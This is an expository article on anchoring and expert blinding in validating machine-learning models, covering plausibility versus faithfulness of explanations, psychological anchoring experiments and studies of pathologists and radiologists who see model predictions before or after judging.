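# Anchoring and Expert Blinding: Eliciting Judgements Before and After Experts See a Model's Output

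## Why it matters whether experts judge before or after seeing the model

Researchers who build a machine-learning model for a specialised field such as medicine or astronomy often check it by computing an explanation of what the model relied on, asking experts whether the explanation makes sense, and reporting how often they agreed. With expert blinding, the experts write down what they expect before the researchers show them what the model produced. The main reason for doing this is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number or suggestion they have already seen.

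Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of going home. It uses eight features, including prior admissions, age and day of discharge. The developers rank the features by their influence on the predictions and ask ten clinicians which ones should matter. Five clinicians answer before seeing the ranking and five after. The ranking puts day of discharge near the top, and the clinicians who have seen it call that feature important far more often than the others do. Whether the developers can count those answers in the model's favour depends on what the same five clinicians would have said without seeing the ranking, and the only evidence of that is the other five clinicians' answers.

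The models use ordinary features, but published results do not settle how much each should count. Past admissions and length of stay were among the strongest predictors in *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence*. *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, which used Japanese records, ranked age high, together with blood tests and the previous year's hospitalisations. In *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*, patient demographics as a whole contributed only 2.5% to the hospital-wide model's decisions, compared with 18.4% for diagnoses and comorbidities. A clinician who sees a model rank age first or last therefore has no firm consensus to check that ranking against.

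For *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 8,464 admissions to a hospital in Taiwan and ranked its features with SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the inputs. They also had three physicians rate feature importance on a five-point scale. Three features appeared in both top tens, which the researchers took as support for the model. This support is weak, because two top tens drawn at random from 41 features, the most their model used, would share two or three on average. The physicians also put immunodeficiency and solid tumours near the top, while the model gave them very little weight. The researchers suggested that doctors already manage such children so closely that fewer of them need early intensive care. They may well be right, but a check can hardly count against a model if agreement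 is treated as support and disagreement is explained afterwards. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the physicians had seen the SHAP ranking before rating.

Experts often check a model's explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers 61 studies, and clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of them.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the readmission example |
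|---|---|---|
| Expectation | What an expert judges, and records, before seeing any output of the model | A kidney specialist rates kidney function "strong" before the developers show the ranking |
| Informed judgement | What the same or another expert judges after seeing the model's output | The specialist sees kidney function in seventh place and changes the rating to "moderate" |
| Explanation | An account of why a model gave its prediction | The ranking of the eight features |
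| Anchoring | The pull of a judgement towards a value or suggestion met beforehand | A clinician who would have put day of discharge last puts it fourth after seeing it second |
| Hindsight bias | The tendency, after learning a result, to overstate how far one expected it or would have expected it | On hearing that Friday discharges come back more often, a clinician remembers having always thought so |
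| Contamination | Any influence of the model's output on a judgement that is meant to be independent of it | The questionnaire lists the features in the order of the model's ranking |

A model's output includes its predictions as well as its explanations. Anchoring and hindsight bias are effects in people, and psychologists have measured both in professionals and students. Contamination is a fault in a study, and it can occur even if the expert makes no mistake.

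*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure whether language models reason as experts do, in tasks from supernova classification to sepsis prediction. To save the experts' time, the team had OpenAI's o3 deep research search the literature and draft criteria for scoring models' explanations. Ten experts then removed wrong entries, added missing ones and refined the list until they were satisfied. The tool supplied citations and the experts could change anything, so the final criteria may be very good. But they don't show what the experts would have written without seeing a draft. If the models being scored tend to emphasise the same things as the drafting tool, some of the measured "expert alignment" is one model's agreement with another.

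### What expert agreement measures

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* describes a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information is implausible but entirely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it. Such an explanation can also hide a spurious correlation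 that produced the prediction, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses this danger for language models.

Expert agreement with an explanation is direct evidence only of its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. A kidney specialist's expertise does not include what this particular model computed. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

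Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model. For example, the developers could swap the day of discharge between patients and see whether the predictions change, which needs no clinician.

Researchers still treat an explanation's plausibility as evidence that it is faithful to the model. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, found that many of the features SHAP ranked highest were ones that clinicians already associate with remission, and argued that this demonstrates the biological plausibility of the model's "internal decision logic". The agreement shows that the SHAP ranking is plausible, but it supports a conclusion about the model's logic only if the ranking is also faithful.

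That addition carries a risk, because a ranking like the one on the clinicians' screen is a claim about the model and can be wrong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines the family of methods to which SHAP belongs. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when a feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. It therefore depends on which columns count as features. As an invented example using the paper's formulas, suppose that knowing age alone shifts a prediction by 10 points, kidney function alone by 12, and both together by 16. Age then gets 7 points of credit and kidney function 9. If the table gains a second, identical kidney column and every prediction stays the same, one common version of the method gives age 6 points and each kidney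 column 5, which moves age into first place.

Experts may give little thought to whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with a heatmap and a score for the heatmap's faithfulness, then asked them to rate whether they would recommend the model, from −2 to 2. On chest X-rays, placing the heatmap over the correct part of the lung instead of elsewhere raised the doctors' trust by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high, and by 1.11 points even when the score was close to zero. Raising the faithfulness score from low to high added 0.82 points when the heatmap was in the right place and 0.11 when it was not, and neither difference survived the correction for 36 tests. (The paper prints the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is 0.0014, which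 fits the results it marks as significant.) The models were imaginary and the researchers drew the heatmaps by hand, so the contrast was starker than in practice. One doctor said the deciding factor was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

Whether experts judge before or after seeing a model's explanation depends on how researchers measure its plausibility. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), most studies either have people rate the explanation or compare it with one that people wrote. Experts can rate an explanation only after seeing it, but they can write their own beforehand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, defines plausibility as alignment with human expectations. By that definition, the comparison is the sounder measure, provided that the experts wrote their explanations before seeing the model's.

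### Why agreement needs independence

Most developers want to know whether the relation the model has learned is real and not just plausible, for example whether day of discharge affects readmission or only reflects how this hospital keeps records. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accuracy and faithfulness together cannot answer this. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither tests whether the model has learned the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

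One clear example comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who studied networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps accurately showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the film. Positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers revealed the source. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals. The heatmaps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease, and telling them apart took knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

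Such knowledge has to come from outside the model, and experts are an obvious source. But an expert who formed a view by reading the explanation may just be repeating it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose the developers give even odds that the model's relation between day of discharge and readmission is real, and take the ranking to be faithful. Blinded clinicians agree with the model about the feature 80% of the time if the relation is real and 50% of the time if it is spurious. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the relation is real, once a clinician agrees, is

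(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%.

Clinicians who have seen the ranking agree more readily, 90% of the time if the relation is real and 85% if it is spurious. If half the relations are real, the probability that one they agree with is real is 0.45 / 0.875, or about 51%.

| Hypothetical figures | Blinded clinicians | Clinicians who saw the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agree if the relation is real | 80% | 90% |
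| Agree if the relation is spurious | 50% | 85% |
| Agree overall | 65% | 87.5% |
| Probability that the relation is real, after one agrees | 62% | 51% |
| Probability that the relation is real, after one disagrees | 29% | 40% |

The contaminated study provides almost no information, yet it looks like the more successful validation because its agreement rate in the third row is 87.5%, compared with 65% for the blinded study. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the top two rows, which is 1.6 for the blinded clinicians and about 1.06 for the others. If each clinician's answer were independent of the rest, agreement among five blinded clinicians would raise the probability from 50% to 91%, while agreement among five who had seen the ranking would raise it to only 57%.

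Even blinded experts sometimes agree with a model about a spurious relation, which is why the table includes the 50%. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, found an example in intensive-care records. One measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood was the most important variable both for predicting deaths and for predicting fifteen clinicians' ratings of risk. The clinicians were thinking of physiology, but the model used the measure largely as a sign of whether a patient was on a ventilator. A study that compared only the names of the top features would have recorded perfect agreement.

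### Learning and bias

The calculation depends on exposure raising agreement mostly where the relation is spurious, which may not happen. A ranking might remind clinicians of a mechanism they had overlooked, such as patients who go home on a Friday waiting longer for a first visit from a community nurse, whereas a spurious feature would bring no such mechanism to mind. If exposed clinicians agreed 95% of the time when the relation was real and still only 50% when it was spurious, their agreement would raise the probability that the relation is real to about 66%, more than a blinded clinician's agreement does. Clinicians can therefore change their minds after exposure because they have learned something, and the number who do so does not separate learning from bias.

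In the intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues, clinicians rated the risk of 126 patient groups, each defined by a rule from a model, without seeing how many patients in each group had died. Some of their disagreements with the data exposed faults in the data. The database gave ventilated patients, whose responses nobody could assess, the lowest possible coma score. As a result, a group whose scores suggested they were close to death had a mortality of 19%, compared with 28% for patients with low scores who were not on a ventilator. Other disagreements exposed errors in the clinicians' judgement. They overestimated the danger of being over eighty and underestimated that of high blood urea. If the clinicians had seen the death rates first, they might have corrected themselves about urea. They might also have dismissed their doubts about the coma scores, and the coding error could have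 gone unnoticed.

Without a known right answer, it is hard to tell whether a model's output has improved an expert's judgement or anchored it. In *DECODE* (2026), experts worked out what a model's internal features represent, with the help of clusters of labels on which several automated explainers agreed. On ambiguous features, the clusters redirected the experts' first hypotheses, which may have been useful. Experts who looked at the clusters before forming a view also risked anchoring, while two participants who consistently formed their own hypothesis first showed no anchoring. This is weak evidence, because there were only two of them and they chose their own way of working. The labels also had no ground truth, so nobody could check which redirections were improvements.

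Bias and learning therefore need different tests. To detect bias, the developers vary the model's output and keep the facts the same. They give some clinicians the model's actual ranking and others a version with two features deliberately swapped. Clinicians who move as far towards the altered ranking as towards the actual one are following the ranking, whatever reasons they give. To detect learning, the developers need a standard that came from neither the clinicians nor the model, such as a trial that varied the day of discharge. They then check whether the clinicians' judgements after seeing the ranking are closer to that standard than their expectations were. The developers must record those expectations before showing clinicians the ranking, because seeing it can influence their answers.

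## How far an outside number moves an expert's estimate

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that vary a number people see while keeping the facts the same. In the best-known versions, the number has nothing to do with the question, so any effect it has on people's estimates is bias.

### Wheels, house prices and dice

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked groups of people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Each group first watched a wheel of fortune spin to a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, called the anchor, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose anchor was 10 and 45% in the group whose anchor was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

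Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed a simple measure of the pull, the anchoring index. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 36%.

At 0% the anchor has no effect, and at 100% the estimates lie as far apart as the anchors do.

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested anchoring on people who value houses for a living. They had estate agents and students look round a house and estimate its value, giving everyone the same information except for the listing price. According to EdgeProp, a property website, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The anchoring index from these averages is 14,550 / 30,000, or about 49%. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment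 with the same kind of task, in which the index was 67% for agents and 86% for students.

According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand finance site that seems to describe Northcraft and Neale's experiment, 81% of the agents said the listing price had no effect on their decision, compared with 63% of the people from outside the trade. If these are the same agents, the 81% cannot all be right. The other 19% would have had to produce the whole gap of $14,550 alone, which would put their valuations about $77,000 apart in response to listing prices only $30,000 apart.

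A listing price gives an agent some information about a house, whereas the experts in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) were told that the number they saw was random. As Englich (2006) recounts in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in the courtroom, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years of experience read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

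Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers ran the experiment again with junior lawyers who rolled the dice themselves. The dice were loaded to produce a three or a nine. The lawyers wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand, and those with the nine again gave longer sentences. When asked after the sentencing, 79% said the demand was irrelevant to their decision. Englich suggests that, because of this timing, some of the other 21% had noticed its influence.

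These experiments were small. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) calculated their effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Cohen's d was 0.71 for the random-demand experiment, which had 39 participants, and 0.80 for the dice experiment, which had 52. These are fairly large effects by the usual rules of thumb, but the confidence interval around the 0.71 runs from almost zero to about twice that value.

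Legal professionals were no better than estate agents at noticing the anchor's influence. In another experiment, defence lawyers read a rape case with a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months. Those who saw 34 months recommended longer sentences for their own client, though none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. Englich also found that experts in criminal law were much more certain of their sentences than other lawyers, but that this certainty did not correlate with how far the anchor had moved them. Developers therefore learn little by asking clinicians whether the model's ranking influenced an answer, or how confident they are in that answer.

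### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust towards an answer that seems right, and stop too soon. They showed this with a starting point that people produced themselves. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The first few steps gave a larger partial result in the descending version, and neither group adjusted far enough from its partial result to reach the correct answer, 40,320. If insufficient adjustment is the cause, anchoring should grow when people are short of time or attention. It should also occur only when the anchor is visibly wrong, because people have no reason to adjust from a plausible number. The main objection to this account is that plausible numbers also anchor people.

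Strack and Mussweiler proposed that anchoring works through selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. In their account, a judge deciding whether a sentence should be above or below nine months first imagines that nine months is right and thinks of facts that would justify it. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the judge settles on a number. This predicts that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. It also predicts that experience offers little protection, because an experienced judge can find more supporting facts. Englich and colleagues tested the first prediction by repeating the dice experiment, but had participants sort words into incriminating and exculpatory as fast as they could before sentencing. Those with the high demand sorted the incriminating words much faster than those with the low one. In another test, an anchor for the height of the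 Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its width less than estimates of its height. If the number alone were responsible, the two effects should have been equal.

The third explanation, Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, is that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe. Nine months sounds long to a judge who has just read "three months", so the judge gives a smaller number even though their view of the theft hasn't changed. If this is right, the effect should disappear when people express the same belief without using the scale, for example by saying which of two thefts is worse. Bystranowski and colleagues expected scales with fixed limits to show less anchoring as well. Their results pointed in opposite directions depending on the experimental design, and none of the legal experiments they collected was meant to test the theory.

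The explanations have different consequences for the clinicians in the readmission example. Suppose the developers show them that day of discharge accounts for 30% of the model's total feature influence, and a clinician who would have said 10% says 20%. Under insufficient adjustment, the clinician started at 30% and stopped adjusting too early. Under selective recall, the clinician thought of Friday patients who were readmitted, and those memories will also affect any written comments and later answers. Under scale distortion, the clinician's view has not changed, and a different response format might recover it, which is one argument for asking in ordered categories.

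Recent evidence does not settle which explanation is right. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied the conditions the theories disagree about. Distracting people with a second mental task increased anchoring, as insufficient adjustment predicts. The researchers concluded that their results fitted that account, or one based on noise in people's judgements, better than selective recall. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence of the movement in a single direction away from the anchor that the model requires, and argued for discarding the model in its current form. Both papers could be right if attention limits anchoring through some process other than step-by-step adjustment. Bystranowski and colleagues suspect that each theory explains only some cases.

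### Replications and meta-analyses

Anchoring is one of the more secure findings in psychology. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of 0.825 on a scale much like Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. The interval is narrow only because there are so many experiments. About 94% of the variation between results was due to something other than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect for any particular group of experts or kind of question.

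Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Schley and Weingarten describe the publication bias in this literature as extensive but still find a large effect after allowing for it. Their preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported that correcting for bias reduced the estimate only slightly. Bystranowski and colleagues estimated that 14 effects were missing from each of their two sets of legal experiments, and adding them cut the averages by almost a third. They warn that such corrections work poorly when the true effect differs from study to study, as it does here.

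One set comes from studies that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and the other from studies that compared people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one.

| Cohen's d in legal experiments | Anchor against no anchor | High anchor against low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, after correction for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
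| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number from a party to the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant number | 0.59 | 0.65 (two effects only) |

Legal professionals moved less than lay people in both designs, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures count law students as professionals, which may hide part of the benefit of experience. Englich's review concluded that expertise gives no protection, but experiments with forty or fifty lawyers could not have detected a difference as small as the one in the table. In the experiment with 1,968 people, those who thought they knew more about a question also moved less. In the later house-price experiment, agents moved less than students (67% against 86%). Expertise probably reduces anchoring a little but plainly doesn't remove it.

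Even within one profession, the effect of anchors varies widely. In experiments by Franck and colleagues that included experienced international arbitrators, the effect size (d) for high versus low anchors was 1.75 in one comparison and 0.03 in another, with about a hundred participants in each. Anyone who had run only the second comparison would have concluded that anchors don't affect arbitrators.

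An anchor's relevance matters more than the table suggests. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when the number was random or measured something other than what people were estimating. In the experiment with 1,968 people, anchors that carried less information about the answer had less effect. The dice and wheel experiments are famous partly because they are extreme cases, and they probably understate how far an informative number moves people.

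Numbers that just happen to be nearby have almost no effect on estimates, so a questionnaire's page number is unlikely to change a clinician's answers. Critcher and Gilovich reported that a number could anchor people who weren't asked to compare anything with it. However, *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust (2021)*, a blog post on replications in psychology, cites a replication with a d of 0.04, and Shanks and colleagues reached the same negative conclusion in 2020.

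A large replication of the standard procedure has also caused some confusion, because it found a larger standardised effect (d) than the original study even though people's estimates shifted less on every question. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this by how effect size is defined. A shift of ten points gives a d of 1 if individual answers typically vary by ten points and 0.5 if they vary by twenty, so a smaller shift can yield a larger d when people agree more closely. The original researchers also calculated their figure differently, by averaging over 15 questions. For developers who want to know how far a ranking moves clinicians, the shift itself or the anchoring index is a better first measure than d.

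*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of how anchoring affects the prices at which people would buy or sell something. Early experiments found strong and consistent effects, but later ones found them weaker and less consistent.

Attempts to reduce anchoring have had mixed results. Englich cites a 1996 experiment in which warning people about anchoring beforehand did not reduce it. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that used some debiasing technique, and the experiment with 1,968 people confirmed this. The evidence that paying people for accuracy helps is weaker. Studies that did so showed less anchoring on average, but payment made little or no difference in the experiment, which is the better guide because studies that pay participants may differ from the rest in other ways. A page break between the anchor and the question also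 had little effect, so putting the model's ranking on one screen and the questionnaire on the next is no substitute for hiding the ranking.

A second, competing number can weaken anchoring. Englich and Rost kept the defence's demand at one month and varied whether the prosecution asked for three or nine. The prosecution's demand moved the sentences only when the prosecution spoke first. In the wider legal literature, a competing number was associated with weaker anchoring in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, but not in those that compared high anchors with low ones.

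In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no reliable way to measure how susceptible a particular person is to anchoring. Choosing experts who resist it is therefore impractical. Developers can estimate the effect on a group of clinicians but cannot tell which of them it has affected.

### What to expect from a model's output

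A model's output is usually informative, unlike a roll of the dice, so an expert who moves towards it may be right to do so. Suppose a clinician and a model each estimate a patient's risk of readmission, with unrelated errors of the same typical size. Averaging the two estimates is then the most accurate way to combine them. If some clinicians see a model estimate of 10% and others see 40% for the same patient, and all of them average correctly, the two groups' mean estimates will differ by about 15 points. That is half the 30-point gap between the model's estimates, so the anchoring index will be about 50%. If the model's typical error is half the clinician's, the best combination gives the model four-fifths of the weight, and the index rises to about 80%.

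The 49% for Northcraft and Neale's agents therefore does not by itself show that they were irrational. Sellers usually set a listing price on the advice of their own agent, who bases it on data such as recent sales, according to EdgeProp. An agent who trusts that process should give the price some weight, but Northcraft and Neale's agents were wrong to believe they had given it none. For the judges and lawyers given a random demand, the correct index was zero, so their experiments are cleaner evidence of bias despite their size.

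If a clinician moves halfway to the model's estimate, half the weight in the new answer comes from the model, so the answer gives the developers less independent support, even if the move was justified.

The pull is likely to be strong when experts check a model. The output is relevant, and experts usually know that the developers think well of it. It often measures exactly what the experts must judge, as when they see a ranking of features and then rank the features themselves. The experts may also know less about the question than one would expect from their titles. A cardiologist knows heart failure well but has probably never had to say how much the day of discharge counts compared with age, and there is no settled answer in published models. In the experiment with 1,968 people, more extreme anchors also had larger effects, so a ranking that puts an unexpected feature first may move clinicians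 most on the feature where their own opinion would have been most useful.

A model's output should move an expert's estimate less when it measures something different from what the expert is asked to judge. Based on Schley and Weingarten's results, seeing only a predicted risk of 30% should affect a clinician's rating of the importance of kidney function less than seeing the ranking would. The predicted risk may still have some effect, because a high risk can bring to mind the reasons a patient might be in danger.

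These predictions rest on experiments with single numbers, mostly without a model. Rankings, heatmaps and written rationales also supply reasons, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Direct evidence comes from experiments on advice, including advice from AI systems. Researchers usually measure how far each person moves from their own first estimate toward the advice, called the weight of advice, instead of comparing two groups.

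## What seeing a model's prediction does to expert judgement

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from an expert's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a clinician estimates a patient's risk of readmission at 40%, sees that the model gives 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight on the model's prediction is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the clinician had stayed at 40%, and 1 if they had moved to 60%.

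The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme weights when the two are close. A clinician who says 58%, sees 60% and ends at 63% has a weight of 2.5, although the estimate moved by only 5 percentage points. Weights fall below 0 when people move away from the advice. Many researchers replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides these reactions against the advice.

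Another option is to run a regression on all the answers together, estimating how much the final estimates depend on the first estimates and how much on the advice. The choice of method can change the result a good deal. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.41 for one AI adviser after dropping cases where the first estimate was close to the advice and limiting the ratios to between 0 and 1. A regression, which gives more influence to cases where the two were far apart, put the weight at 0.55.

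Some researchers use a normalised version instead:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The clinician who went from 40% to 50% still scores 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The score always lies between 0 and 1 and is undefined only if all three numbers are the same. But it ignores direction, so a clinician who drops from 40% to 30% after seeing the model's 60% scores 0.25, the same as one who rises to 45%.

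Averages also hide how people used the advice. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every clinician moved halfway to the model's figure, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore reports how often people changed their answer, and the weight they gave the advice when they did.

### Pathologists and a model that counts tumour cells

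Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment with experts, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over fifteen years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, but pathologists often disagree about it.

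Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The researchers used a real model's predictions instead of inventing them. The model was trained on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

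Seeing the model's prediction reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The mean normalised weight on the model's prediction was 0.51, and a regression gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the model's. Experts relied on the model more under time pressure, which raised the normalised weight from 0.48 to 0.54. Those with more years in the field relied on it somewhat less.

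Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the model led an expert into error. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires, and treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the threshold to the model's side. This corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times (about 7% of all assisted estimates). By this count the model did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

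The 7% probably understates how readily experts gave up correct judgements for bad advice. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert was already wrong, so the share must be higher among cases where the model was wrong and the expert right. The countdown didn't make overturned judgements more common (there were 19 with it and 19 without), but those made under time pressure were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 for the others.

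Rosbach and colleagues interpret the movement towards the model as anchoring, but a weight of about a half does not establish that. The model was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so giving the two roughly equal weight was sensible. The experts also seemed to tell good advice from bad, since the model's regression weight was 0.74 where the model was closer to the truth and 0.30 where it was further away. However, part of that difference would appear even if nobody had looked at the model, because a first estimate that was worse than the model's was often a slip. A second look tends to correct slips, which moves the expert towards the truth and usually towards the model as well.

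The experiment's main weakness is that no group judged the images twice without the model. Experts don't give exactly the same answer on two occasions, and the normalised weight counts any change as reliance. Suppose a pathologist says 40% at first, ignores the model's 60%, and is equally likely to say 36% or 44% two weeks later. The normalised weights are 0.14 and 0.20, which average 0.17 even though the pathologist made no use of the model. The ordinary formula gives −0.2 and 0.2, which correctly average zero. The regression has a related problem, because the first estimate is a noisy record of what the pathologist sees in the image. The model's estimate reflects the same tissue, so it will help to predict the second estimate even if the pathologist ignored it. The true pull was probably somewhat weaker than 0.51 or 0.44. Some of it may also have come from the explanations on the screen,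 which showed example images and the cells the model had detected.

Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with earlier average weights of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 for British general practitioners who saw a cancer risk score. The last figure comes from *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, which also reports early findings that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own view. This is compatible with the finding that extreme anchors have larger effects, because someone who covers 30% of a 50-point gap moves 15 points, while someone who covers half of a 20-point gap moves 10.

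An expert's estimate can shift a lot without changing their decision. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed 157 general practitioners 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer, first without and then with an algorithm's risk score. The doctors' inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. A developer who asks clinicians only yes-or-no questions could miss most of a model's influence.

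### Seeing the model first or second

The pathologists all worked alone before they saw the model's output. To find out what difference that makes, researchers need a comparison group that sees the output from the beginning.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran such a comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-healthcare company Mars. For each of 40 X-rays of dogs, the radiologists marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven of them saw the model's output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them. The output gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle.

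Radiologists' final answers matched the model on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately, and on 89% when they gave a provisional answer first. The gap is small partly because the model flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have matched it 89% of the time. Agreement on flagged findings is a better measure of the model's influence. Radiologists who saw the output immediately accepted 71% of these, compared with 65% for those who answered first. With so few participants, this difference was significant only at the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1.

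The most persuasive evidence comes from the red triangles that flag high-scoring findings. A finding that scores 59% is hardly different from one that scores 61%, but only the second gets a triangle, so a jump in acceptance at 60% suggests that the triangle itself had an influence. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the output at once and 11 points for those who answered before seeing it.

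The radiologists who answered first show an 11-point jump, which is odd because they had not yet seen any flags for that image. Later revisions can't explain most of it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements afterwards, and only 47 of those changes adopted a flagged finding, out of roughly 1,160 flagged ones. The jump may come from the small number of findings close to the threshold, or from fitting straight lines to a relation that isn't straight. The effect of the flag is therefore probably nearer to the 13-point difference between the two groups than to the full 24 points. Fogliato and colleagues could not have noticed this without the radiologists who answered first.

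The 70 revisions amount to only 5% of the cases in which a provisional answer differed from the model's, although the model was more accurate than the radiologists (94% against 90%). A recorded answer seems to act as an anchor too. It protects the radiologist's own view from the model's influence, but perhaps makes the radiologist too reluctant to change it. These radiologists also found the model useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its output immediately, though this difference could be due to chance. Answering first did not take noticeably longer.

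On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the model's output before answering were correct 96% of the time when the model was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the model was wrong, they were correct 62% of the time, compared with 66%. The differences are within a few standard errors, but they are in the direction one would expect if radiologists who saw the output first followed the model more closely.

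Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who saw the output at once also agreed more with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If experts all saw the same ranking beforehand, some of their consensus comes from the ranking. This matters because developers often treat consensus as a sign that the experts are right.

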